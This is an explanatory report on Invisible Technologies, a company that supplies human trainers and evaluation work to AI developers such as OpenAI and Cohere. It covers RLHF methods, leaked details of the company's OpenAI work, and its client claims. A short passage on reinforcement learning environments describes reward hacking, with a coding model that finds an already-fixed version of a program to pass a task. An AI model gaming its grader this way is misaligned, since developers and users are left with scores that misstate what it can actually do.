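# Invisible Technologies' work for OpenAI and other frontier AI developers

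## What Invisible Technologies sells to AI developers

Invisible Technologies is a private American company that supplies people and software to firms that build or use artificial intelligence. It is best known for AI training, for which it recruits people to write, rate and correct the text that models such as ChatGPT learn from. These workers, usually contractors, are called AI data trainers. The customers for this work are frontier AI developers, or AI labs, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Invisible calls them "model builders". A second business helps ordinary companies, from banks to sports teams, use AI.

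### From outsourced chores to AI training

Francis Pedraza founded Invisible in 2015. According to Asplund's *Invisible at $134M in revenue*, a note for the research firm Sacra, the company started as a virtual assistant service and grew to handle repetitive, high-volume work for businesses. *Control Freak*, Martin's (2025) Forbes profile of Pedraza, describes early jobs such as screening résumés, staffing chatbots and rewriting product descriptions. The work was slightly too complicated to automate fully. Few customers wanted the service, venture capitalists disliked services businesses, and by early 2020 the company had lost four cofounders and was close to failing.

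DoorDash, the food delivery company, rescued Invisible. In March 2020 DoorDash was racing Uber Eats and Grubhub to sign up restaurants and needed people to import menus and prices, but the pandemic had shut the outsourcing firms that usually did so. The work was far from AI research but posed a similar operational problem, which was to find many remote workers quickly, give them exact instructions and check their work. Two years later OpenAI approached Invisible for help with a model that made things up, and other AI developers followed.

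Matt Fitzpatrick has run the company since January 2025, when he succeeded Benjamin Plummer as chief executive and Pedraza was executive chairman. He came from the consultancy McKinsey, where he headed QuantumBlack Labs, its AI software and research arm, according to Invisible Technologies' announcement at the time. His background is in selling AI to large businesses, and the company's description of itself has shifted toward that market. By September 2025 it called itself an "AI software platform for the enterprise" and placed human feedback work under one of five components, the "Expert Marketplace". This looks more like repackaging than a retreat from the labs, because the company's current leadership page lists a head of "RL Data Lab", Jenny Bright, whose job is to build data and evaluation infrastructure for model builders.

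### How human feedback enters a model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge quantity of writing from the internet. This makes it fluent and gives it a lot of information, but it does not make it good at doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI partly fixed this in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI. Their account of the hiring does not mention Invisible, but the procedure explains what the company later sold.

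1. People write model answers. The contractors received prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some that they wrote themselves, and composed the answer a good assistant would give. OpenAI then trained its existing model, GPT-3, to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and the training set for it held about 13,000 prompts.
2. People compare answers. For each prompt the contractors saw between four and nine answers from the model and ranked them. Ranking is an efficient use of a person's time, since an ordering of nine answers contains 36 separate pairs.
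3. A second model learns to predict those judgements. This "reward model" reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number.
4. The main model trains against the reward model. It answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to label anything at this point.

Steps two to four together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The link between rankings and scores is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

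P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A, and a two-point lead for A means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The last step also adds a penalty that grows as the main model drifts from its fine-tuned starting point. Without it, the model could learn to get high scores that no longer reflect what people like.

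Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, the share of answers with invented material fell from 41% to 21%. Pedraza says OpenAI came to Invisible because of such hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

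Developers collect comparisons even though people can write good answers, because judging is much easier than writing, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on these methods. A person may recognise the better of two poems without being able to write either. The judgements are noisy, though, and OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the labellers and the researchers, rather than to "human values" in general. Whoever recruits the labellers therefore has some influence on the product.

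AI developers have added steps to the training process since 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer sequence called post-training, in which model-generated text has replaced much of the human-written material for fine-tuning. The labs also began to ask for harder work from more qualified people, so the change was not the setback it could have been for companies that sell human-written text.

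### Why developers buy this labour, and from whom

Pedraza's explanation is that AI researchers lack expertise in other fields. He said in Reuters' *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers* (2024) that OpenAI has excellent computer scientists, but that they are not necessarily experts in Swedish history or chemistry. Invisible hires people with relevant degrees for each project and manages them, so the lab does not have to manage hundreds of people itself.

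Invisible also sells speed. Fitzpatrick said in Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI* (2025) that a client may expect the company to line up 50 experts in computational biology overnight and deliver usable data within a week. He described most of its work as short sprints by very specialised people. A lab that hired them all itself would have little for them to do a month later.

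Both men are selling something, but buyers and competitors give a similar picture. Barber and Denain, writing in early 2026 for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at labs and at companies that build training material. One founder said the advantage of the established data suppliers is that "they have the guys". The accounts differ on what is scarce. In an article for prospective customers, Invisible Technologies argues that expertise is the bottleneck and that no amount of hiring by the labs will solve it. Another founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the difficulty is managing them and controlling quality. The second view seems more accurate. It also implies that a supplier's position is less secure, because a lab can learn to manage people.

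Barber and Denain heard that some labs are moving substantially more work in-house, which lets them avoid paying a supplier's margin and keep their training priorities private. OpenAI has reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers to teach its models financial analysis. Lambert describes a typical contract with an outside supplier for human preference data as worth about $500,000. He says the data arrives in batches, and much of the early material is thrown away while the buyer and seller work out what they want.

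The work has shifted towards people with specialist knowledge. Fitzpatrick calls the industry's early business "commodity labeling", in which people marked pictures as cat or dog. Trainers then helped models with school mathematics and fluent conversation, which students could do. "A year ago, we could get away with hiring undergraduates," Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of the AI developer Cohere, told Reuters in 2024 about his company's trainers. By then Cohere was using licensed physicians, financial analysts and accountants. *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering*, published by The Decoder, describes the same change at Scale AI, Toloka and Turing, three of Invisible's competitors.

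An emergency doctor who works for another competitor, Mercor, described this work to Fast Company Middle East. She gives the model cases that have puzzled her at work, where real patients differ from the textbook, and looks for where it fails. Then she writes the answer she would have wanted, for instance with one possible diagnosis ranked higher. Better-qualified trainers have tended to earn more, though unevenly. In 2024 Invisible paid up to $40 an hour, while Labelbox said it paid as much as $200 for subjects like quantum physics. Generalists still have a role, and Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, says models still need steady training on basic problems.

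### The current catalogue

On the 2026 page where it addresses AI developers, Invisible Technologies advertises these services:

| Service | What the developer gets |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning environments | Simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores from rubrics and checks that experts designed |
| Agentic and tool-use training | Data and environments that teach a model to carry out work in many steps, use software tools and recover when one fails |
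| Custom evaluations | Tests made to order, which look for a model's weaknesses in safety, quality and accuracy |
| Off-the-shelf training data | Finished datasets, ready to use |
| Multimodal and multilingual training | Data that combine text, images, audio and video, or that cover more than 95 languages |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts and answers by experts, for a model to imitate |
| RLHF | Thousands of expert comparisons between answers |

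The page now lists reinforcement learning environments at the top and the two services from the InstructGPT method at the bottom, which reflects where demand has gone. Barber and Denain describe an environment as a set of actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and something to act on. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In one of their examples, the model must build a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. The model tries many times, and training reinforces whatever worked.

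In RLHF, a reward model scores answers according to human preferences. Here the grader is usually automatic, either a software test or another model marking against a rubric. Experts write the task and define success instead of judging answers. If they define success badly, models find ways to earn the score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding model, for example, might look up a later version of the program in which somebody has already fixed the bug. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, and several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%.

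Evaluations use much of the same expertise for another purpose. They measure what a model can do, whereas environments train it to do better.

Invisible does not advertise its prices. For the market as a whole, Barber and Denain heard that a typical task costs $200 to $2,000 and that contracts often reach six or seven figures per quarter. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that a replica website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. It also counts more than 35 new companies selling environments, so Invisible is entering a crowded market. Invisible already had competitors in the older trade. In early 2024, *Alignment-as-a-service*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, named it among the smaller alternatives to Scale AI.

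The company also advertises a network of more than 22 million experts. In 2024 Pedraza spoke of 5,000 people in over 100 countries. The two figures almost certainly measure different things. The larger one presumably includes anyone Invisible could reach through its recruiting channels, and the company does not say how many of these people have ever done paid work for it.

### Four kinds of evidence

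Many suppliers in this trade decline to name their clients, Fast Company Middle East reported, and trainers often do not know whose model they are improving. The labelling instructions that buyer and supplier agree on normally stay inside the lab, according to Lambert. Public information about Invisible's work comes from leaks, press interviews, client statements and the company's own marketing.

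Leaked internal documents are the most direct evidence of the work. They can show what instructions trainers received on a given project and what the client cared about. But they are incomplete, and somebody chose which ones to leak. An instruction sheet cannot establish that the project was typical or that its data was used to train a released model.

In 2024, Reuters asked the clients Pedraza had named to confirm his claims. Cohere and AI21 confirmed them, Microsoft did not, and OpenAI did not respond. The story of OpenAI's approach, at least as Pedraza told it to Reuters, is therefore one side's recollection.

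A company counts as a confirmed client only if it has said that it is one. Such a statement is the best proof of a commercial relationship, since a company has little reason to invent a supplier. Clients rarely disclose how much they buy or for which model, and some of their statements reach the public through Invisible, which naturally chooses flattering ones.

Marketing is good evidence of what a company offers, but not of how much work it has done. In January 2025, Invisible said that 80% of the leading AI model providers trusted it. On its 2026 page for developers, it says it trains more than 80% of the leading models. The first figure counts providers and the second counts models, and neither claim comes with a list of those counted. Lambert's textbook warns about data vendors that listed firms they had never worked with as customers. Nothing suggests that Invisible has done this, but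 a logo on a supplier's website is only the supplier's own claim that it worked with that customer.

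## The work for OpenAI in leaked documents and press reports

Two news stories, published 17 months apart, supply most of what outsiders know about Invisible's work for OpenAI. Business Insider's *An outsourcing firm cut dozens of contractors* (2023) draws on screenshots from Invisible's internal Slack and a recording of a staff meeting. The outlet also interviewed a contractor who had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and it verified his identity and employment before granting him anonymity. The 2024 Reuters article on expert trainers relies on an interview with Pedraza and on one unnamed source who knew how OpenAI collected its data. The leaked material is the stronger evidence, because the managers in that meeting were talking to their own staff and had no reason to impress a reporter.

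### The layoffs of March 2023

The Slack screenshots showed that hundreds of Invisible contractors were working with OpenAI to train its GPT models. Invisible called them "advanced AI data trainers". According to the contractor, the trainers improved the models' coding and creative writing, or trained the models to stop saying certain things.

By March 16, 2023, Invisible had laid off 31 of them. The layoffs looked odd from the outside, because ChatGPT was very popular, Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI two months earlier, and OpenAI was still hiring across its business.

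Kamron Palizban, Invisible's vice president of operations, explained the cuts at an all-staff meeting that month, saying that OpenAI's business needs had changed and it wanted fewer contractors. Many of the people who lost their places had worked on projects that did not give OpenAI a high enough return on investment. He also described OpenAI as "on the cusp of getting a lot more clarity" about its direction, which suggests that it was still working out what data it wanted.

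Grace Matelich, a partner and operations manager, said Invisible had picked the 31 based on performance, using measures such as "quality" and "throughput", the amount of work a person completes. She said some contractors had underperformed, and others were still in training and had not "hit their bar for certification". She told the people who remained that they were there because managers had "faith and trust" in them.

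These explanations are compatible, because OpenAI decided roughly how many people it would pay for and Invisible decided which ones. The 31 people laid off were not a large share of those Invisible had working for OpenAI, between 3% and 16% if "hundreds" means anything from 200 to 999. Managers said that many of them could move to a different OpenAI team, so part of the layoff may have been a transfer of people between projects. Business Insider does not report how many moved.

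### One task, step by step

The trainers' most basic duty was to read conversations between the model and its users and pick out messages that might be illegal, private or offensive, or that were full of errors. The contractor also demonstrated a longer task for Business Insider:

1. He opened an internal work browser and looked at his team's task list.
2. He chose a task, for example "Have a conversation about a random topic with browsing disabled", and typed a query.
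3. The model produced four responses.
4. For each response he opened a drop-down menu and selected the kinds of error it contained, such as factual inaccuracy, bad grammar or harassment.
5. He gave each response a number from one to seven. The article calls this a ranking of how severe the errors were, but seven meant "basically perfect", so in effect it was a quality score.
6. He wrote what he thought a perfect response would be and submitted it.
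7. The result went to OpenAI and to quality checkers at Invisible, and he moved on to the next task.

Much of this resembles what OpenAI's researchers had asked of their own contractors for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had them rate the overall quality of an answer from one to seven and mark whether it had particular faults, such as hallucination, violent content or failure to follow the instruction. Invisible's trainers were probably following a design that OpenAI had already developed.

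A single task of this kind can produce a fair amount of training data. Suppose the contractor scores the four responses like this:

| Response | Score | Responses it beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | B, C, D |
| B | 5 | C, D |
| C | 3 | D |
| D | 2 | none |

That makes six comparisons (3 + 2 + 1), each of which could help train a reward model. The answer he wrote himself could serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning.

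Scoring four responses yields at most six pairwise preferences, and fewer if any scores tie, because two responses with the same score give no preference between them. Ties would be common on a seven-point scale. Even if each score were random and equally likely, four responses would receive four different scores only about 35% of the time (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 out of 7⁴). Answers from one model to the same prompt are likely to resemble each other, so the true share could well be lower.

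Six comparisons from one task are also less useful than six from separate tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons within a task were highly correlated. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely and predicted new ones worse. They solved this by feeding in all the comparisons from a prompt together.

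Nobody has reported what OpenAI did with the results of Invisible's tasks. It may have trained a reward model on the scores, or used them only to measure how good the current model was. For InstructGPT, the researchers trained on rankings and used the one-to-seven ratings for evaluation. The written answers look more like training material, since a developer would have little reason to pay someone to write a perfect reply each time just to test a model. No public evidence ties a particular batch of Invisible's work to a released version of ChatGPT.

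### Pedraza's account of 2022

Reuters gives the fullest press account of how the relationship began. OpenAI, then little known, contacted Invisible in the spring of 2022, before it launched ChatGPT. Pedraza said the problem was that an early version of the chatbot hallucinated when people asked it questions. "You couldn't trust the answer," he said. He said OpenAI needed "an advanced AI training partner" to provide reinforcement learning with human feedback. He added that by September 2024, more than 1,000 of Invisible's 5,000 people were contract workers serving OpenAI alone.

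Pedraza told the story again on the Pioneers of AI podcast, in *The start-up fixing AI's errors*, and dated the approach to "early 2022". He recalled that users could talk the early models out of answering that two plus two equals four. He said Invisible quickly hired people with master's degrees and doctorates, in subjects as narrow as nineteenth-century French Beaux-Arts. Invisible and OpenAI's research teams worked out ways to make the model answer wrongly, graded the answers, wrote better ones, and considered what new data might correct the weakness. The grading and rewriting have the best independent support of anything in Pedraza's account, because they match what the contractor showed Business Insider.

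The origin story has much less support. Martin repeats it in the Forbes profile. The three versions agree on the date to within a few months, but Pedraza is the source of two of them and presumably of the third. Nobody from OpenAI has publicly described the approach.

The InstructGPT paper, which OpenAI published in March 2022, is consistent with Invisible having arrived that spring. Its results showed that OpenAI had reduced hallucination but not solved it. Ouyang and colleagues had hired workers through Upwork and Scale AI, not Invisible. They used the same two suppliers to recruit a separate group, to test whether people who had produced none of the training data would also prefer the new model.

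The paper also gives context for Pedraza's wording. OpenAI had already run the whole RLHF procedure with about 40 contractors, so it did not need an outside company to introduce it. Its researchers wrote detailed instructions for the contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room, which is manageable with 40 people but not with several hundred. OpenAI more likely needed many qualified people quickly, and someone to manage them.

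*OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (Albergotti and Matsakis, 2023), an article on the news site Semafor, reported that OpenAI had brought on roughly 1,000 remote contractors in six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said the company had 375 employees. About 60% of the contractors labelled data, and the other 40% were programmers who created examples to teach a model software engineering. A South American developer who took OpenAI's unpaid five-hour test said he had to explain in written English how he would approach each problem before solving it.

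This 1,000 and the 1,000 that Pedraza mentioned are separate figures. Semafor's estimate, from January 2023, covers contractors from any source, and Semafor named no supplier. Pedraza was speaking 20 months later about Invisible alone. Business Insider cited Semafor's figure as close to 1,000 "data-labeling contractors", although only about 600 of them did labelling. Some of the programmers may well have come through other firms, since Turing, a competitor of Invisible, collected coding examples for OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Inside Turing, the company gathering human data for every major AI company*. It is unknown how many of Semafor's 1,000 worked through Invisible.

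If the Slack screenshots and Pedraza's figure are both accurate, Invisible's workforce for OpenAI grew from hundreds in March 2023 to more than 1,000 in September 2024, and the layoffs would have been a brief cutback in a growing account. But no outside source has confirmed Pedraza's figure, and he did not say whether it counted people active at one time or everyone with access to OpenAI projects.

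### OpenAI's Human Data Team

According to the unnamed source in the Reuters article, OpenAI's Human Data Team works with trainers to gather specialised data. Researchers propose experiments, for example to reduce hallucinations or improve the model's writing style, and carry them out with trainers from Invisible and other vendors. The source said that dozens of these experiments run at any one time, some using software that OpenAI built and others using the vendors' own tools.

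OpenAI's job advertisements confirm that the team exists and that it relies on outside suppliers, though they name none. The *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns* turns a research need into a data collection campaign, agrees with the researchers on how to measure quality, and tracks the results. The posting mentions GPT-5, so the arrangement outlasted the models that Invisible's contractors were training in 2023. The *Program Manager, Human Data* works more closely with the trainers. This person writes the instructions, defines what counts as success, and calibrates the trainers, which presumably means getting them to apply the instructions consistently. The manager then reviews the labelled data in OpenAI's internal tools and sends back feedback.

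OpenAI therefore designs the work and makes the final judgement of its quality, while Invisible finds and manages the people and runs its own checks on what they produce. This arrangement also helps explain the events of March 2023. When a client runs dozens of experiments, some will disappoint, and the people on them either move to another or leave. Palizban's remark about projects with a poor return and the offers of places on other OpenAI teams fit this pattern.

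It also means that the task the contractor demonstrated was one of many. Other Invisible trainers may have been doing different work for OpenAI in the same week. Vendors also don't supply everything the Human Data Team uses. OpenAI says the team generates synthetic data, which a model writes instead of a person, and draws on signals from within OpenAI's products.

### OpenAI's silence

OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider or Reuters, and declined to discuss its hiring practices with Semafor. Invisible did not respond to Business Insider either, though Pedraza spoke willingly about OpenAI the following year. No public OpenAI document appears to name Invisible as a supplier.

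That would be more telling if OpenAI still routinely named its suppliers. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper about a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, reported that 10 contractors from Upwork had provided about 25% of the data and 46 from Surge AI about 75%. It also reported that the five most productive contractors had supplied around half of the data. The InstructGPT paper, a few months later, was less detailed but still named its two suppliers.

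Later documents contain much less. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said the model had learned from publicly available data and from data "licensed from third-party providers", without naming the providers. In *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), the credits for the version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, OpenAI thanks 25 outside testers by name, as well as Microsoft and Be My Eyes, which helped bring the technology to blind users. It lists three of its employees under "alignment data", including Long Ouyang, the lead author of the InstructGPT paper, but mentions no contractors or companies that supplied them. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, part of a Stanford University project that scored developers on openness, gives the company zero for disclosing the licences for GPT-4's training data.

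According to Pedraza, Invisible started work just as this openness was ending, so its absence from OpenAI's later publications is weak evidence against his account. Invisible is also missing from OpenAI's list of outside companies that process its customers' data, updated in July 2026, but this is weak evidence too. The list covers services such as cloud hosting, customer support and content moderation, and a company that only produces training data would not obviously belong on it.

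OpenAI is thus not a confirmed client, but the evidence that Invisible worked for it is strong. Internal messages, a recorded meeting and a contractor whose employment a news outlet verified all point to a substantial operation in early 2023, and the person who spoke to Reuters said Invisible's trainers were involved in OpenAI's experiments the following year. Pedraza is the only source for how the work started and how large it became.

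### Whether the work continues

No news report from 2025 or 2026 appears to establish whether Invisible still trains models for OpenAI. The most recent specific evidence is the Reuters article of September 2024. A year later, Bloomberg's *Scale AI Rival Invisible Technologies Valued at Over $2 Billion* (2025) called Invisible's role in helping to train OpenAI's technology its "claim to fame", but this describes its reputation and could be true even if the work had ended. The host of the Pioneers of AI episode, from 2025 or later, spoke of OpenAI as a current partner. Pedraza did not correct her, but his answer was about 2022.

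Invisible's own publicity is inconclusive about whether OpenAI is a client. The client logos on the page of Fitzpatrick's (2025) funding announcement, *Invisible Technologies raises $100M to make AI work in the enterprise*, do not include OpenAI's, but AFCEA NOVA's sponsor profile, *Invisible Technologies*, names OpenAI as a client.

OpenAI still buys this kind of work from at least one supplier. A Wired report, summarised in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, describes a project with Handshake AI in which contractors submit real documents, spreadsheets and code from their past or current jobs.

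The press sometimes reports it when OpenAI drops a supplier, as in Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). There seems to be no similar story about Invisible. This is only slight evidence that the relationship survived, because the Meta deal had made Scale AI newsworthy in its own right. Since the work comes in short projects, OpenAI could also have stopped sending Invisible new ones without either company having to announce it.

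## Other clients, as they and Invisible describe them

Cohere and AI21 are the only AI developers that have confirmed to a news outlet that they use Invisible. Both told Reuters in 2024, when Microsoft would not confirm that it was a client. AI21 has said nothing more, so it is unknown what it bought or when. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, has said much more, and two of its employees have let Invisible use their names in its publicity.

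For the other developers, the evidence ranges from fairly good to almost nonexistent. In its September 2025 funding release, Invisible Technologies says it has trained foundation models for Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It also names both on its 2026 page for AI developers. Companies of that size would probably object to a false claim repeated for a year, so some commercial relationship is likely. Its nature is less clear. The release also lists Microsoft among the enterprises that use Invisible to "operationalize AI", which could mean help with an internal business process rather than a Microsoft model. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, appears only as a logo.

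Google and Apple each appear as clients in one older profile. Invisible's profile on the jobs site Built In Dublin lists OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cohere. Its sponsor profile, published by the defence technology association AFCEA NOVA, lists OpenAI, Apple, Microsoft and Cohere. Invisible presumably supplied both texts, and neither describes any work for Google or Apple.

The claim that the French developer Mistral and the search company Perplexity are clients rests on a single outside source. Asplund writes in *Invisible vs Mercor* that Invisible signed multi-year contracts with both, as well as with Microsoft, Cohere and AI21, but he does not say how he knows.

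No public source appears to name Anthropic, Meta or xAI as a client, though a few details could mislead a reader. In its description of the 2025 podcast episode *The Humans Behind AI*, The Neuron promises to reveal who is teaching "ChatGPT and Claude how to think" and then introduces an Invisible employee. Claude is Anthropic's model, but the phrase is a hook for a general audience. Sacra links Anthropic's RLHF work to Surge AI, an Invisible competitor, although a lab can use several suppliers. Charlie Songhurst sits on the boards of both Invisible and Meta, which is not evidence of a contract.

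### Cohere and the test of Command A

Cohere has used Invisible since at least Command R, an earlier model. Wojciech Galuba, Cohere's director of data and evaluations, says in an interview that Invisible Technologies published as *Cohere outperforms competitors in agentic enterprise tasks with Invisible evaluations* that Invisible helped train Command R to hallucinate less. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang told Reuters that he had personally used Invisible's trainers to find a way to teach a model to pick out relevant information from a large data set. The two men may well be describing similar work, since a model that answers from documents it has looked up is less likely to hallucinate.

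The interview is mainly about Command A, a model for businesses that Cohere released in March 2025. Cohere wanted to know how well it would handle customer service and questions about company policy, which a model can get wrong even if it does well on standard tests. Cohere asked for people with doctorate-level knowledge of science, mathematics and databases, and for others who knew human resources, retail or aviation. They judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

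Cohere's technical report, *Command A* (2025), explains how its human evaluations worked:

1. Annotators wrote most of the prompts from scratch, so that rival models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Cohere cut the collection to about 800, of which 350 were general, 150 tested reasoning and 300 concerned code.
2. An annotator read a prompt and two answers, one from each model, in random order.
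3. The annotator scored each answer from one to five and could mark common faults.
4. The annotator then said which answer was better, and whether it was much or only slightly better, or called a tie.

An average of 65 people contributed to each full comparison between two models. Cohere turned their choices into a win rate, in which a tie counts as half a win:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

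Cohere's technical report does not appear to name Invisible. Cohere credits "specially trained human annotators" with the evaluation and thanks its internal annotators. It also mentions data vendors for the first stage of training, specialist vendors for safety, and external annotators for languages other than English, but does not name the companies.

The only evidence of Invisible's part in the evaluation is therefore its own case study. The caption of the main results chart in the launch announcement, Cohere (2025), credits "specially trained human annotators". Invisible Technologies reproduces the caption but changes those words to "Invisible human annotators". The change is probably fair, since Galuba gave an interview about the project, but it doesn't establish that Invisible supplied all the annotators.

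*Command A* lists both Galuba and Jesse Willman as authors, so Galuba is certainly a real witness. Invisible's 2026 page quotes Willman calling the company "a trusted partner". The same sentence appears in the middle of Galuba's interview in the case study, where it may be a pull quote that lost its attribution in the layout. Either way, Invisible edited these testimonials, and they are weaker evidence of quality than of the relationship.

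Besides testing the model, Invisible provided annotators who helped Cohere expand into 10 languages and did fine-tuning in rare programming languages, according to the case study. *Command A* suggests that such work would have been more worth paying for in coding than in mathematics. New synthetic examples barely improved Cohere's larger coding models, which still needed human annotation. In mathematics, synthetic data worked better than human-written data.

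### What a 51.7% win rate measures

Invisible puts a "51.7% average win rate" at the top of the case study. A rate of 50% means people liked the two models equally. In a comparison of 800 prompts, Command A would score 51.7% with 340 wins, 147 ties and 313 losses, a lead of 27. Chance could move the result of one such comparison by about three percentage points either way, so 51.7% is practically the same as 50%.

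A draw was still a good result for Cohere, because Command A runs on two graphics processors, while Cohere says other models typically need up to 32. But the result compares Cohere's model with its rivals and does not measure Invisible's contribution. Good evaluators make a win rate more accurate, which can lower it as easily as raise it.

Measuring Invisible's contribution to training would require comparing versions of the model trained with and without its data. Cohere published a similar comparison for "polishing", the last stage of training, in which it adjusted the model to human preferences. The model's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts, from 41.4% to 51.4% on reasoning and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code. Those gains came from the whole stage, which used data from several sources, and Cohere has published no such comparison for any single supplier.

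It is also unclear where 51.7% comes from. *Command A* gives these win rates for the model:

| Opponent | General | Reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 51.4% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49.0% | 49.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 47.2% | 30.7% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | 71.7% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% |

The six rates against GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, the rivals in the launch announcement, average 50.3%, and all 15 rates average 53.9%. In the technical report, 51.7 is Command A's score on Taubench, an automated test in which a model acts as a customer service agent for a shop and an airline. The other two headline results in the case study are also benchmark scores, so Invisible may have mislabeled this one. The match could also be a coincidence, or the figure could be an average over comparisons that Cohere did not publish.

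According to the case study's title, Cohere "outperforms competitors". Its Command A model did outperform the two Llama models, but it was about level with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. GPT-4.5 Preview, which the case study does not mention, beat Command A in all three categories, by a wide margin on reasoning.

### Client lists that change

Invisible has described itself to several audiences, and the well-known clients it names vary. The profile for the retail conference Shoptalk and the funding release both date from 2025. The profile on the World Economic Forum site mentions the funding round, so it is from September 2025 or later. The Built In Dublin profile is undated, but its "more than 5,000 experts" matches the number Pedraza gave in 2024. Invisible Technologies' page for AI developers, *We train the world's leading AI models*, is also undated.

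| Where | AI developers named | What the "80%" counts |
|---|---|---|
| Built In Dublin profile | OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cohere | No such claim |
| AFCEA NOVA profile | OpenAI, Apple, Microsoft, Cohere | Models |
| Shoptalk profile | AWS, Microsoft, Cohere | Models |
| Invisible Technologies, funding release | Cohere, Microsoft, AWS | Model providers |
| Fitzpatrick's funding announcement | AWS, Cohere, ElevenLabs, Microsoft | Models |
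| World Economic Forum profile | Microsoft, AWS, Cohere | Companies |
| Invisible Technologies, page for AI developers | AWS, Cohere, ElevenLabs, Microsoft | Foundation models |

OpenAI, Google and Apple are absent from every list that definitely dates from 2025 or later. This does not show that their contracts ended, because most of the lists open with "including" or "such as" and were never meant to be complete. AI21, for example, is missing from all seven lists, although it confirmed in 2024 that it was a client.

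A supplier may drop a client's name because the client has withdrawn permission to use it, a new contract forbids publicity, or other names would appeal more to the businesses it hopes to win. The omission of OpenAI is still a little surprising, because Bloomberg introduced Invisible by its work for OpenAI in the same week as the funding release. OpenAI may have asked not to be named, or the work may have ended, but no public evidence points to one explanation over the other.

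A web archive saved a copy of the page for AI developers in September 2026, so the page was public then, but Invisible could have written the list months earlier and not looked at it since. Old pages that still name OpenAI may likewise describe a relationship that had already ended when they were archived.

### The 80% claim

It matters whether "80%" refers to developers or models. A developer may release a dozen models, so a supplier could work for most developers but on only a small share of their models. A profile on the AI, Data & Analytics Network's site says Invisible trains more than 80% of the "model providers" themselves, which must be a slip. The Neuron goes further and calls Invisible the company behind 80% of "the world's top AI model training". That would be a share of all the work, which Invisible does not claim in any of its own texts.

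Without Invisible's list, an outsider can test the claim only roughly. If there are ten leading providers, "more than 80%" means at least nine. A reasonable ten for 2025 might be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and DeepSeek. Even if every source is right about Invisible's clients, including the weakest source, Invisible has worked for six of these. For the claim to be true, three of the other four would also have to be clients, though no source names them.

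If the list includes AI21, Apple and Perplexity in place of Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, the total reaches nine and the claim holds. The wording is also loose enough that one short project years ago would count as training a model. The claim may be true under some definition, but without the list, readers can learn little more from it than that Invisible has worked for many well-known developers.

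### The chatbot that launched six months early

Many of Invisible's success stories don't name the client. A third-party collection, *Invisible Technologies B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes*, has 16 entries, about 10 of them anonymous. At least two of those involve AI developers, described as "a leading enterprise AI company" and "a major AI development firm". An anonymous client may also appear elsewhere under its own name, so there may be fewer clients than stories. For example, the enterprise AI company wanted more accurate answers from retrieved documents, which would fit Cohere.

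Invisible Technologies says a major AI development firm wanted a chatbot that would answer questions reliably, but earlier contractors had missed the firm's targets for quality and volume. The firm's researchers were spending their time running human feedback work by hand. This work included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and adversarial natural language inference, in which people try to fool a model about whether one statement follows from another.

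Invisible says it was processing more than 500 data points within 24 hours of the client approaching it. In under two months it had 487 people completing over 5,000 tasks a day, or about ten each. It moved whole teams between tasks within hours when the researchers asked. Accuracy reached nearly 95%, and the client launched its chatbot six months sooner than expected.

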